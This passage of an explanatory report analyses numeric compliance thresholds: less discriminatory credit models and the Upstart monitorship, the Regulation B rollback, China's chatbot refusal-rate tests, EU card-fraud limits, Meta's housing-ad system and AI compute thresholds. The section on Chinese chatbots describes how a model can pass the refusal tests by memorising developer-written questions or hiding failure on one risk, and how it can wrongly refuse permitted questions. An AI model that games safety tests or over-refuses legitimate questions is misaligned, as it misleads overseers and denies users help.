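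Under one proposed test, a court would ask whether the alternative model can reasonably be expected to do as well as the lender's on new applicants, with a significantly smaller gap between groups. The court would have to consider how complex each model is and how much data was used to build it. If a lender used a simple formula because it had few records, a plaintiff should not win just because an elaborate neural network fits those records better.

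The choice of data also depends on the court's goal. Suppose two models look equally good during development, and the lender picks the one that turns out to have the larger gap among real applicants. Blaming the lender seems unfair, because it could not have known. But if the court is deciding which model the lender should use from now on, it makes sense to include the data from real applicants. For a similar reason, Laufer and colleagues doubt that courts should punish lenders for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory, since even an honest search will sometimes reject the best candidate.

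### Arguments over tiny losses

For lenders, the harder question is often how much performance to give up for a less discriminatory model. According to Black and colleagues, business executives usually make the final decision and may ignore the fair lending team's advice. The tolerance for lost performance is nearly always ad hoc, and one vendor called the question of how much to accept "the source of half of my misery in life".

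Some modellers would not accept any loss, rejecting alternatives with a KS of 0.49 if the existing model had 0.50. Others treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who repays above a random borrower who defaults, so guessing gives 0.5. A difference that small is far below what a lender can normally measure. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had records of 79,251 loans but could estimate their model's AUC only to within about ±0.0035, a margin 3,500 times as large.

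Lenders were less strict about performance loss in other situations. The vendor who gave the KS example asked why a lender that lets a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it cannot accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. The question is fair, but a lender might reply that it cannot avoid deterioration over time, whereas it would be choosing this loss. A former regulator reported that several companies allowed no loss at all to reduce disparities, citing their interest in profit.

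The search is often clumsy because many lenders try to avoid disparate treatment by keeping demographic data from the people who build models. At some lenders, the modellers could not see the results of the disparate impact tests. One engineer said that modellers were told only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. Another, who wanted to consider fairness during development, left a company partly because of this separation.

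One lender gives modellers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it. The lender's lawyer explained that someone who ran the tool 150 times could infer the demographic information from the results. Each run shows how the disparity responds to a change in the model, so enough runs would show which inputs are associated with race. The cap reduces that risk, but it also rules out searching through thousands of models unless a separate team does it.

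### Whether regulators should name a number

Most interviewees blamed the inconsistency partly on regulators, who had never said how large a loss was acceptable, and several wanted them to set a numerical limit. With a limit of 1%, a lender could not have rejected a fairer model over a 0.5% loss.

The interviews also show how lenders used the freedom they had. One engineer's firm searched as much of the range of possible models as its budget allowed, and its lawyers approved because the firm used demographic data only to measure the results. Another firm used adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first, which is trained to reduce them. Its engineer found this far more effective than drop-one. Black and colleagues point out that an official list of methods might have excluded both approaches.

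Other lenders used the same freedom to do very little. One lawyer's firm often did not test ordinary credit models, because the models used standard inputs and the lawyer was not sure what the firm would change. Some teams mainly wrote memos justifying disparities to examiners.

This is stronger evidence against prescribing methods than against setting a tolerance. Regulators could say how much performance a lender should be willing to lose and let it choose how to search. But they would have to choose a unit, and lenders variously use AUC, KS, accuracy and forecast profit. A fall in AUC from 0.750 to 0.7425 is a 1% drop, but the model loses 3% of its advantage over guessing, and the effect on profit could be larger or smaller. Lenders would probably also treat the official tolerance as the most they had to give up, just as training to a ratio of 0.80 tends to stop there.

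### The Upstart dispute

An unusually public dispute over such a tolerance involved Upstart, an online lending platform whose models use information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that using this information could raise borrowing costs for graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would test Upstart's models as an independent monitor.

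Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' average income. It adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as the rest.

In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no sign that individual inputs served as proxies for race or sex, but Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates. It recommended looking for an alternative model whenever a statistically significant gap came with a ratio below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. Upstart adopted this recommendation and developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing. Citing operating costs, it planned to use the new method for approval gaps only when the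 ratio fell below 0.80, and would normally use an older method between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor wanted Upstart to use the better, newer method in both cases.

Relman Colfax would not recommend an alternative that created a significant disparity for another group, or that predicted risk much less accurately for one group than for others. Upstart accepted these conditions, but the parties could not agree on when an alternative performed well enough.

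The monitor calculated a range within which the existing model was likely to perform, and accepted any alternative whose estimated performance fell inside it. Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly. These methods can give different answers. Suppose both models make predictions for the same 20,000 borrowers, and the existing model is correct for 80.0% of them and the alternative for 79.7%. Chance could move the first figure by about 0.55 percentage points either way, so the alternative falls within the range and passes the monitor's test.

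The existing model and the alternative make the same prediction for most borrowers. Suppose their predictions differ for 400 borrowers, and the existing model is right about 230 of them and the alternative about 170. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Under Upstart's approach, the alternative is measurably worse and fails.

Both calculations are correct. Upstart's comparison is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate, but it does not show whether a loss of 0.3 points matters to the business, which is what the monitor wanted to know. A range like the one in this example is an imperfect guide to that too. With 2 million borrowers, it would shrink to about 0.055 points either way, and the same alternative would fail even though each mistake would cost the same as before.

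Upstart argued that it had less room for error than a bank because it depended on outside lenders and investors who cared greatly about accuracy. The monitor's estimates of the business effects were mixed. One alternative predicted defaults almost exactly as well as the existing model, but Upstart's model also had to predict early repayment. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, because the existing one was built to maximise performance. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

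Some lenders avoid this problem by fixing the tolerance in advance. If a lender accepts a 5% fall in performance between development and later data, it can accept the same fall for a fairer model. This is cruder than either side's statistics, but it ties the tolerance to a loss the lender already accepts.

### What happens after approval

Under an approval ratio, every loan counts as a benefit, but a borrower who defaults can end up worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that requiring equal approval rates can lower a group's average credit score even when maximizing profit alone would not.

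If a lender earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, it expects to profit only from borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. If a borrower's credit score also rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest 50%. Group B has 100 applicants, with 20 at each of 90%, 75%, 55%, 40% and 25%. To maximise profit, the lender approves 80% of A and 20% of B. If it must raise the ratio of B's approval rate to A's, it loses less money by approving more people from B than by lowering A's rate, because A is much larger. The table gives the average change in score across everyone in B, counting zero for people who get no loan.

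| Requirement | Approved in B | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | +10.5 |
| Ratio of at least 0.50 | 40 | +14.3 |
| Ratio of at least 0.80 | 64 | +6.6 |
| Equal approval rates | 80 | −3.0 |

A moderate requirement helps B because some people are a little too risky for the lender but likely enough to repay that a loan improves their record. A stricter requirement leads the lender to approve people who will probably default. In this example, a ratio of 0.80 leaves B's scores lower than they would be with no requirement, but with different applicants it could have been the best of the four. The right level depends on how many people in the group have each chance of repaying, which the ratio does not measure.

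A loan might help a borrower in ways a credit score doesn't measure, such as by paying for an urgent car repair. The long-run effects may also differ. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates repeated rounds of lending based on 301,526 credit scores. In these simulations, equal approval rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. That result depends on the starting conditions and on how people respond to decisions, so it does not disprove the first result. A lender could check the effects of its own decisions by tracking the scores and defaults of the additional people it approves.

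Coots and colleagues found a related problem in loans to real borrowers. If a lender prices loans accurately, loans to different groups should earn similar returns after allowing for risk. On the platform they studied, the annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% for men and 9.1% for women. The researchers concluded that the platform undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their risk.

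The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers built a model from the same inputs. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated it for women. Adding estimates of race and gender corrected both errors, although the law does not allow lenders to use them this way. AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, yet approval rates fell by three percentage points for Black applicants and rose by 1.5 points for women. Correcting the model would lower the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants, while training it to raise the ratio could make it underestimate their default risk even more.

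A low ratio is thus weak evidence that a model underrates a group, and a lender can overcharge women while its approval rates look balanced. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) similarly argue in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that regulators have focused too narrowly on equal outcomes and should examine how accurately models identify creditworthy people in each group. But comparing profits cannot detect a lender that wrongly refuses some minority applicants and treats the rest fairly, because refused applicants have no loans to compare. The audit also covered only one platform and relied on estimated race and gender. It did not measure borrowers' later credit scores, so it does not show whether the cheaper loans helped or harmed Black borrowers overall.

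### The law since July 2026

The federal government no longer treats disparate impact as a violation of ECOA. The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Act, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the CFPB reads the law's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics as not covering the effects of a practice.

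The same rule restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Upstart proposed one during the monitorship, with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the change practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

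The CFPB's rule does not change ECOA itself, which only Congress can amend. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that lower courts have held that ECOA covers disparate impact, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The Court did hold in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so mortgage lenders remain exposed to such claims whatever happens to Regulation B. For other loans, it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

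*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the CFPB's changes to its fair lending rules. It was the second suit against the changes, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

States can also act under their own laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. Every state also has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, although Gillis and colleagues note that seven exempt most lenders. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits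 do not outweigh. A lender could not show that its model is fair under this test with an approval ratio alone, because it would also need to know who was harmed, how badly, and what the model achieved in return.

Even if disparate impact liability survives in court, lenders may test less. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said that examinations drove their work more than lawsuits did, and the CFPB had stopped examining lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone before it changed the rule. One lawyer added that testing without a legal requirement can increase a company's legal risk. For example, if a lender measures a ratio of 0.75 and keeps its model, a future plaintiff could use that result as evidence.

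## Binding percentage limits on chatbots, card payments and advertising

An employer or lender whose model has a ratio below 0.80 can still try to justify it. Other rules attach a consequence to the percentage itself, so there is less to dispute once it is measured. China limits how often chatbots may refuse questions they should answer or answer questions they should refuse, the EU limits card fraud rates, and Meta accepted limits on the delivery of its housing advertisements in 2022. A developer can train a model towards any of these limits, but can also meet each of them in ways that do little to serve the rule's purpose.

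### Refusing enough questions, but not too many

Companies that file a public chatbot with the Chinese authorities submit a safety assessment. The tests come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 at random from each set. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

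The forbidden questions cover 17 risks, from inciting subversion and promoting terrorism to discriminating by sex or occupation. The permitted questions cover related subjects, such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A chatbot therefore cannot pass by refusing every question about Chinese politics.

With only the 95% minimum, a developer could comply with a chatbot that refuses everything. With only the 5% maximum, a chatbot that answers everything would do. Together, the limits rule out both, and they also rule out refusing at random, which produces the same refusal rate in both sets. In the notation used earlier, the developer has to

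minimize L(θ) subject to R_F(θ) ≥ 0.95 and R_P(θ) ≤ 0.05

where R_F and R_P are the refusal rates on forbidden and permitted questions.

Suppose the model gives each question a risk score and refuses any question above a cutoff. Suppose also that scores in each set follow a bell curve, and that forbidden questions average 2.5 standard deviations higher than permitted ones. A cutoff that refuses 95% of the forbidden questions also refuses about 20% of the permitted ones, while one that lets 95% of the permitted questions through catches only 80% of the forbidden ones. No cutoff meets both limits until the averages are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. The developer therefore has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart, whereas an employer could improve the adverse impact ratio in hiring just by lowering the pass mark.

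A chatbot can meet both limits and still be wrong in most of its refusals. If 1,000 of 100,000 user questions are forbidden, it may refuse 950 of those and 4,950 of the other 99,000, so 84% of its refusals would be mistakes. The actual figure is probably lower, because most everyday questions are further from the forbidden subjects than the test questions are.

It is less clear how strictly these limits bind. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the 2024 document sets the standard for an assessment required under China's rules on generative AI. But TC260 lets a developer report that it meets the requirements "partially" if it explains each failure, and does not specify what the authorities will do about a refusal rate of 94%. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization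 Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It keeps the percentages but moves the refusal limits to an appendix marked "for reference". The catalogue entry for *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classes it as a recommended standard, though regulators can still use it when they review a filing.

### What 300 questions can establish

A chatbot tested on 300 forbidden questions passes if it answers no more than 15. The table shows how often it would pass if the questions were a random sample of all forbidden questions users might ask.

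| Share of forbidden questions the chatbot refuses in the long run | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 92% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |

The test reliably catches a chatbot that refuses only 90%, but it cannot distinguish 94% from 96% with much confidence. A chatbot exactly at both limits passes both tests only about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the long-run rate is at least 95%, a developer should accept no more than eight wrong answers out of 300.

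An average over 17 risks can also hide a complete failure on one. TC260 recommends at least 20 questions for each risk. If a set of 500 has 20 questions about promoting terrorism, a chatbot that answers all 20 and refuses the other 480 still has about a 95% chance of passing. Requiring a minimum rate for each risk would prevent this, but 300 questions spread over 17 risks leave only about 18 for each, too few to measure a rate of 95%.

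The larger weakness is that the developer writes the questions. If the chatbot refuses a harmless question about a historical event, the developer can retrain the chatbot or replace the question. The 2025 standard also encourages developers to collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model and test it again. Its instructions for the refusal test do not tell developers to keep the test questions out of training, so a chatbot could pass by memorising them. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard, which sets the tests for their own products.

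The standard does not define a refusal either, so a chatbot that replies to a question about China's political system with a bland paragraph has arguably answered it. Developers must take measures to make answers accurate and useful, but no percentage applies to either. A developer training to meet the percentage limits therefore has little reason to accept a slightly worse refusal rate in exchange for better answers.

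Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a Chinese chatbot complies by counting its refusals. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions about Chinese politics and the chatbot refuses 40. The chatbot behaved as intended if its developer classed those 40 as forbidden, but it is far over the 5% limit if the developer classed them as permitted. The researcher would need the developer's question sets to find out which applies, but the developer is asked under the 2024 document to submit its assessment to the authorities and need not publish it. The developer of a specialised chatbot can also move permitted subjects outside the chatbot's field into the forbidden set, so a medical chatbot that refuses every question about history may be doing what its developer's test requires.

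### Limits on training data and answers

China also sets percentages for training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer checks a sample, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer then filters all the data and tests the result. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and the minimum is 98% for this check, presumably because software overlooks problems that people would notice.

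These limits apply to the data, not the model's parameters, so a developer can satisfy them before training starts. Sources with 4.8% bad content would each pass the source check, but their combined data would fail the 96% test without further filtering. The sample of 4,000 is large enough to be informative, since data with 5% bad content would pass only about once in 500 tries. But the test limits only the share of bad content, so a dataset of a billion documents could pass with 40 million bad ones.

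The output test uses at least 1,000 questions from a set of 2,000 or more, covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31. The 2025 standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing, so a developer cannot rely on filtering out bad answers before users see them and has to improve the model itself.

### A fraud limit on card payments

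The EU's limits apply to actual losses instead of test questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers "strong customer authentication", in which customers prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a phone. The check reduces fraud but interrupts purchases, and some customers give up. A payment provider may skip the check for an online card payment it considers low-risk, if the provider's fraud rate is low enough for the payment amount.

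| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

For bank transfers, the corresponding rates are 0.015%, 0.01% and 0.005%.

The European Banking Authority explains in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* that a provider calculates one fraud rate for all its remote card payments, not a separate rate for each payment size in the table. A provider with a rate of 0.10% can skip the check on payments up to €100, but not on larger ones. The rate is the value of all fraudulent payments over 90 days, including any money recovered, divided by the value of all payments, whether the provider checked them or not.

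The provider's problem is to decide which payments to leave unchecked. For payment i, let a_i be the amount, q_i the probability of fraud with the check and p_i the probability without it. Let b_i be the benefit of skipping the check, such as fewer abandoned purchases, and let x_i be 1 if the provider skips it and 0 otherwise. With a permitted fraud rate F, the provider has to

maximize Σ b_i x_i subject to Σ a_i × [q_i + (p_i − q_i) × x_i] ≤ F × Σ a_i

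The left side of the condition is the expected fraud in euros, and the right side is an allowance that grows with the provider's total business. The best policy is to rank payments by benefit per euro of additional expected fraud and skip the check from the top of the list until the allowance runs out. Equivalently, the provider skips the check whenever

b_i ≥ λ × a_i × (p_i − q_i)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the benefit that one more euro of permitted fraud would bring. Because fraud counts by value, missing one fraudulent payment of €90 uses as much of the allowance as missing nine of €10. A fraud model trained to classify as many payments correctly as possible would treat all ten mistakes alike.

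The provider has three such problems to solve, one for each combination of fraud rate and maximum amount in the table of limits. It has to solve all three and compare the results, because a stricter fraud rate reduces the allowance but lets larger payments skip the check.

The provider must also estimate p_i for payments it has always checked, although it has never seen what happens when such payments go unchecked. Employers have the same difficulty with applicants they rejected.

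### How safe payments make room for risky ones

Suppose a provider handles €100 million of online card payments in 90 days. The 0.13% limit then allows €130,000 of fraud. With the check, fraud makes up 0.05% of the value of each kind of payment.

| Payments | Total value | Fraud rate without the check | Extra fraud if all skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over €100 | €60 million | Must be checked | None |
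| Up to €100, low risk | €25 million | 0.10% | €12,500 |
| Up to €100, medium risk | €10 million | 0.40% | €35,000 |
| Up to €100, high risk | €5 million | 1.00% | €47,500 |

If the provider checks every payment, it has €50,000 of fraud, and the limit allows another €80,000. Assuming the benefit of skipping a check is proportional to the amount paid, the provider skips checks on the lowest-risk payments first. It can leave all low-risk and medium-risk payments unchecked, plus about €3.4 million of high-risk ones. The overall fraud rate is then exactly 0.13%, but the rate among unchecked payments is 0.26%. If the limit applied only to unchecked payments, the provider could leave €27.8 million unchecked instead of €38.4 million, and none of it would be high-risk.

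The provider can expand its allowance by finding safer customers. Suppose it takes on another €50 million of large payments, checks them all and finds that 0.02% of their value is fraudulent. The allowance rises by €65,000 and fraud by only €10,000. The provider can now stop checking the remaining high-risk payments as well, and its overall reported rate still falls to 0.10%, although people making the riskiest small payments have less protection than before.

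Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the limit. If the aim is to keep total losses small and let providers decide when a check is worthwhile, it doesn't matter which payments contain the fraud. The European Commission also requires a risk score for each payment and forbids skipping the check when the provider detects warning signs, such as malware, unusual spending or an abnormal location. Some of the high-risk payments in the example would probably show one of these signs. But the regulation does not set a maximum score, so the provider decides what counts as "low" risk.

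A provider that exceeds the limit must immediately report it and describe how it will bring the rate down. It has to stop using the exemption only after two consecutive quarters above the limit, and can apply to use it again after one quarter within the limit. A provider whose rate alternated each quarter between 0.15% and 0.12% would therefore keep the exemption, but would have to report to the authorities twice a year. Auditors check the fraud model and the reported rates at least once a year, and an external auditor does so in the first year and at least every three years after that.

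Small providers need a margin for chance, as employers with few applicants do. At the 0.13% limit, a provider with €1 million of payments in 90 days can have at most €1,300 of fraud, so three fraudulent payments of €500 would put it over the limit. According to the EBA, only the provider that wants to skip the check has to be within the limit, so a shop that wants fewer interruptions has a reason to choose a provider with a low fraud rate.

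The European Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on it in November 2025. A provider should therefore check which limits apply before building a fraud model around them.

### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over the algorithms that decide which Facebook users see housing advertisements. It alleged that the algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, under the settlement Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and stopped using one of its audience tools for housing. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to make the audience for a housing advertisement more closely resemble the people eligible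 to see it.

"Variance" here means a gap between two sets of percentages:

gap = ½ × Σ |E_g − D_g|

D_g is group g's share of the views that the advertisement received. E_g is its share of all the advertising views, from any advertiser, that eligible users received in the previous 30 days. Suppose E_g is 60% for white users, 15% for Black users, 15% for Hispanic users and 10% for others, and D_g is 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The differences add up to 20 points, and the gap is half of that, 10%, so a tenth of the advertisement's views would have to move to another group for the shares to match. Meta estimates race from surname and postcode, much as lenders do.

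In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the share of housing advertisements that must have a small enough gap. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists these targets:

| Gap | Advertisements with at least 300 views | Advertisements with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
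| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The settlement therefore does not cap the racial gap for any particular advertisement, and almost a fifth of the larger ones can have a gap of any size.

### Steering an auction

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta built the system. Each time a user reaches a space for an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction, which the advertisement with the highest total bid wins. The system changes a housing advertisement's chances by multiplying part of its bid:

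total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

A program called a controller decides whether to raise the bid for each user. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. After each batch of views, it gains a point for each view by someone in an underserved group and loses one for each view by someone in an overserved group. To protect privacy, Meta adds random noise to these counts and does not give the controller individual users' sex or race. The controller therefore has to infer which views in a batch earned the points.

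The controller's information about the user is a numerical summary of past activity, which also leaves out sex and race. But to earn the reward, the controller has to learn which patterns of activity are more common in the underserved group. A woman whose activity resembles most men's may therefore not get the correction intended for women, as with the hiring model that favoured long hair.

Meta trained separate controllers for sex and race, which vote on each bid. A tie leaves the bid unchanged. The researchers also tested a version that lowers the bid unless the controllers vote to raise it. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of advertisements with a gap above 10%.

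| Version | Sex, simulation | Race, simulation | Sex, live test | Race, live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 51% | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

If 40% of advertisements had started with a racial gap above 10%, a 54% reduction in that share would leave about 18% with such a gap. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the weaker live results to the demands of running the system in production and to differences between simulated and real auctions.

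The training objective does not include the legal threshold of 10%. The controller has information on which groups an advertisement is underserving but not by how much, so it keeps pushing the gap towards zero even when it is already below 10%. Constrained models tend to stop at the limit, and this approach avoids that. But the controller also works on advertisements that already comply, and the reward does not direct it to concentrate on those just above 10%.

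### What the targets allow

Meta reports its figures every four months to an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024. Imana and colleagues explain that Guidehouse recalculates the gaps from totals that Meta supplies and compares the results with the targets. It cannot inspect Meta's internal data and does not run its own advertisements, so it can find arithmetic mistakes more easily than errors in the totals.

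The targets are measured in views rather than people. In Imana and colleagues' example, an advertisement is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, so men and women account for equal numbers of views. If the eligible shares are also equal, the gap is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have learned about the home.

The targets also count every advertisement equally, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, with 1.3 billion views in total, and found that the most-viewed 19% accounted for 79% of the views. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could exempt the most-viewed 19%, meet its 81% target for race and leave most views uncorrected. The reviewer's comparison with the targets would not reveal the exemption. The researchers do not claim that Meta does this,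 and in 2023 the Justice Department said that the system would operate on all housing advertisements.

The settlement does not require total views to stay the same, so Meta could close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group.

### Outside tests of reach and cost

Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. They labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement so that the system would apply to it. The advertisements were actually about other subjects, such as golf, a hair product, universities and insurance, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements.

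The system reduced the racial gap from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. For sex, the gap was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs, so the system had little to correct.

These results rely on an estimate of the eligible shares that Meta uses, which Imana and colleagues could not see. As the estimate, they used the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system. If the system had skewed all of those audiences in the same direction, the estimate would have shifted too, and the gaps would still have looked small. The tests do show that the system makes the audiences of different advertisements much more alike.

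The figures for reach and cost do not depend on this estimate. With the system, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The researchers compared groups in six pairs for the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown more often to Black women. In four of the pairs, both groups saw less of the advertisement. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach a smaller but more balanced audience, and some of the people the settlement was meant to help might become less likely to see the advertisement.

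The researchers then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally between four separate campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Balancing the audience therefore does not have to reduce reach. But the method targets people by race and sex, which the settlement forbids Meta to offer to housing advertisers. Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using estimated race, and the law on disparate treatment might make that harder to defend than a controller that never receives anyone's race.

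Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements, for which it has no binding target. When Imana and colleagues labelled an advertisement for the hair product as housing, about 43% to 44% of its views came from Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55% to 60%, closer to the 60% to 65% it had without the system. This limited evidence, from one product and three audiences, suggests that the binding target made a difference. Court oversight of the housing settlement, and with it Meta's obligation to meet the housing targets, was due to end in June 2026.

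### Who measures, and what a developer can adjust

| | Chinese refusal limits | EU fraud limits | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The developer, or an assessor it hires | The payment provider, with yearly audits | Meta, with an outside reviewer checking the calculation |
| When | At filing and after important updates | Over a rolling 90 days | Every four months |
| What they measure | Answers to test questions | All remote card payments | Housing advertisements with at least 300 views |
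| What the developer can adjust besides the model | The questions | The mix of safe and risky payments | Which advertisements exceed the gap, and how often the same person sees one |

The EU's fraud limit is the hardest to meet on paper without also meeting it in practice, because fraud victims lose money and usually complain. People don't complain about advertisements they never saw, and a user whose question a chatbot wrongly refuses can't know how the chatbot scored on the test.

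Chinese regulators could make the refusal test harder to prepare for by adding secret questions. The same questions can be used to test any text chatbot, but a shared secret test would be more difficult to create for hiring software because inputs differ between products. The EU could apply its limit only to unchecked payments, as in the example, although customers would then face more checks.

For advertising, Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of views and setting separate targets for large and small advertisements. Meta would have to change its system as well as its reports to meet a target based on people, because the controller currently earns the same reward for showing an advertisement to one woman ten times as for showing it to ten women once each.

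## Compute thresholds for frontier models

A compute threshold is a legal threshold on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Unlike refusal, fraud and selection rates, which measure what a model does, it applies to an input to training. The developer can therefore calculate before training starts whether a planned model will cross the threshold, and can stay below it by training on less data. The developer doesn't need to allow for sampling error or use a smooth approximation. But legislators chose these thresholds to identify the models most likely to be dangerous, and a developer can stay below one without making its model any safer.

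### The lines in late 2026

| Law | Line | In effect | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
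| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Published safety protocols, for developers above the same revenue line |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ or more | January 2026 | A risk management plan and user protection measures |

The EU's threshold is the lowest. Developers who release a model for free under an open-source licence have a further reason to stay below it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such models lose their exemption from some documentation duties once they count as a systemic risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

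The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can rebut this presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and can include actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, and the extra duties for models with high-impact capabilities apply while it decides. It can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if that model is as capable as the most advanced ones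 or has an equivalent impact.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk systems. According to the summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, which would include the 10²⁵ presumption. The Commission can change that number separately. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

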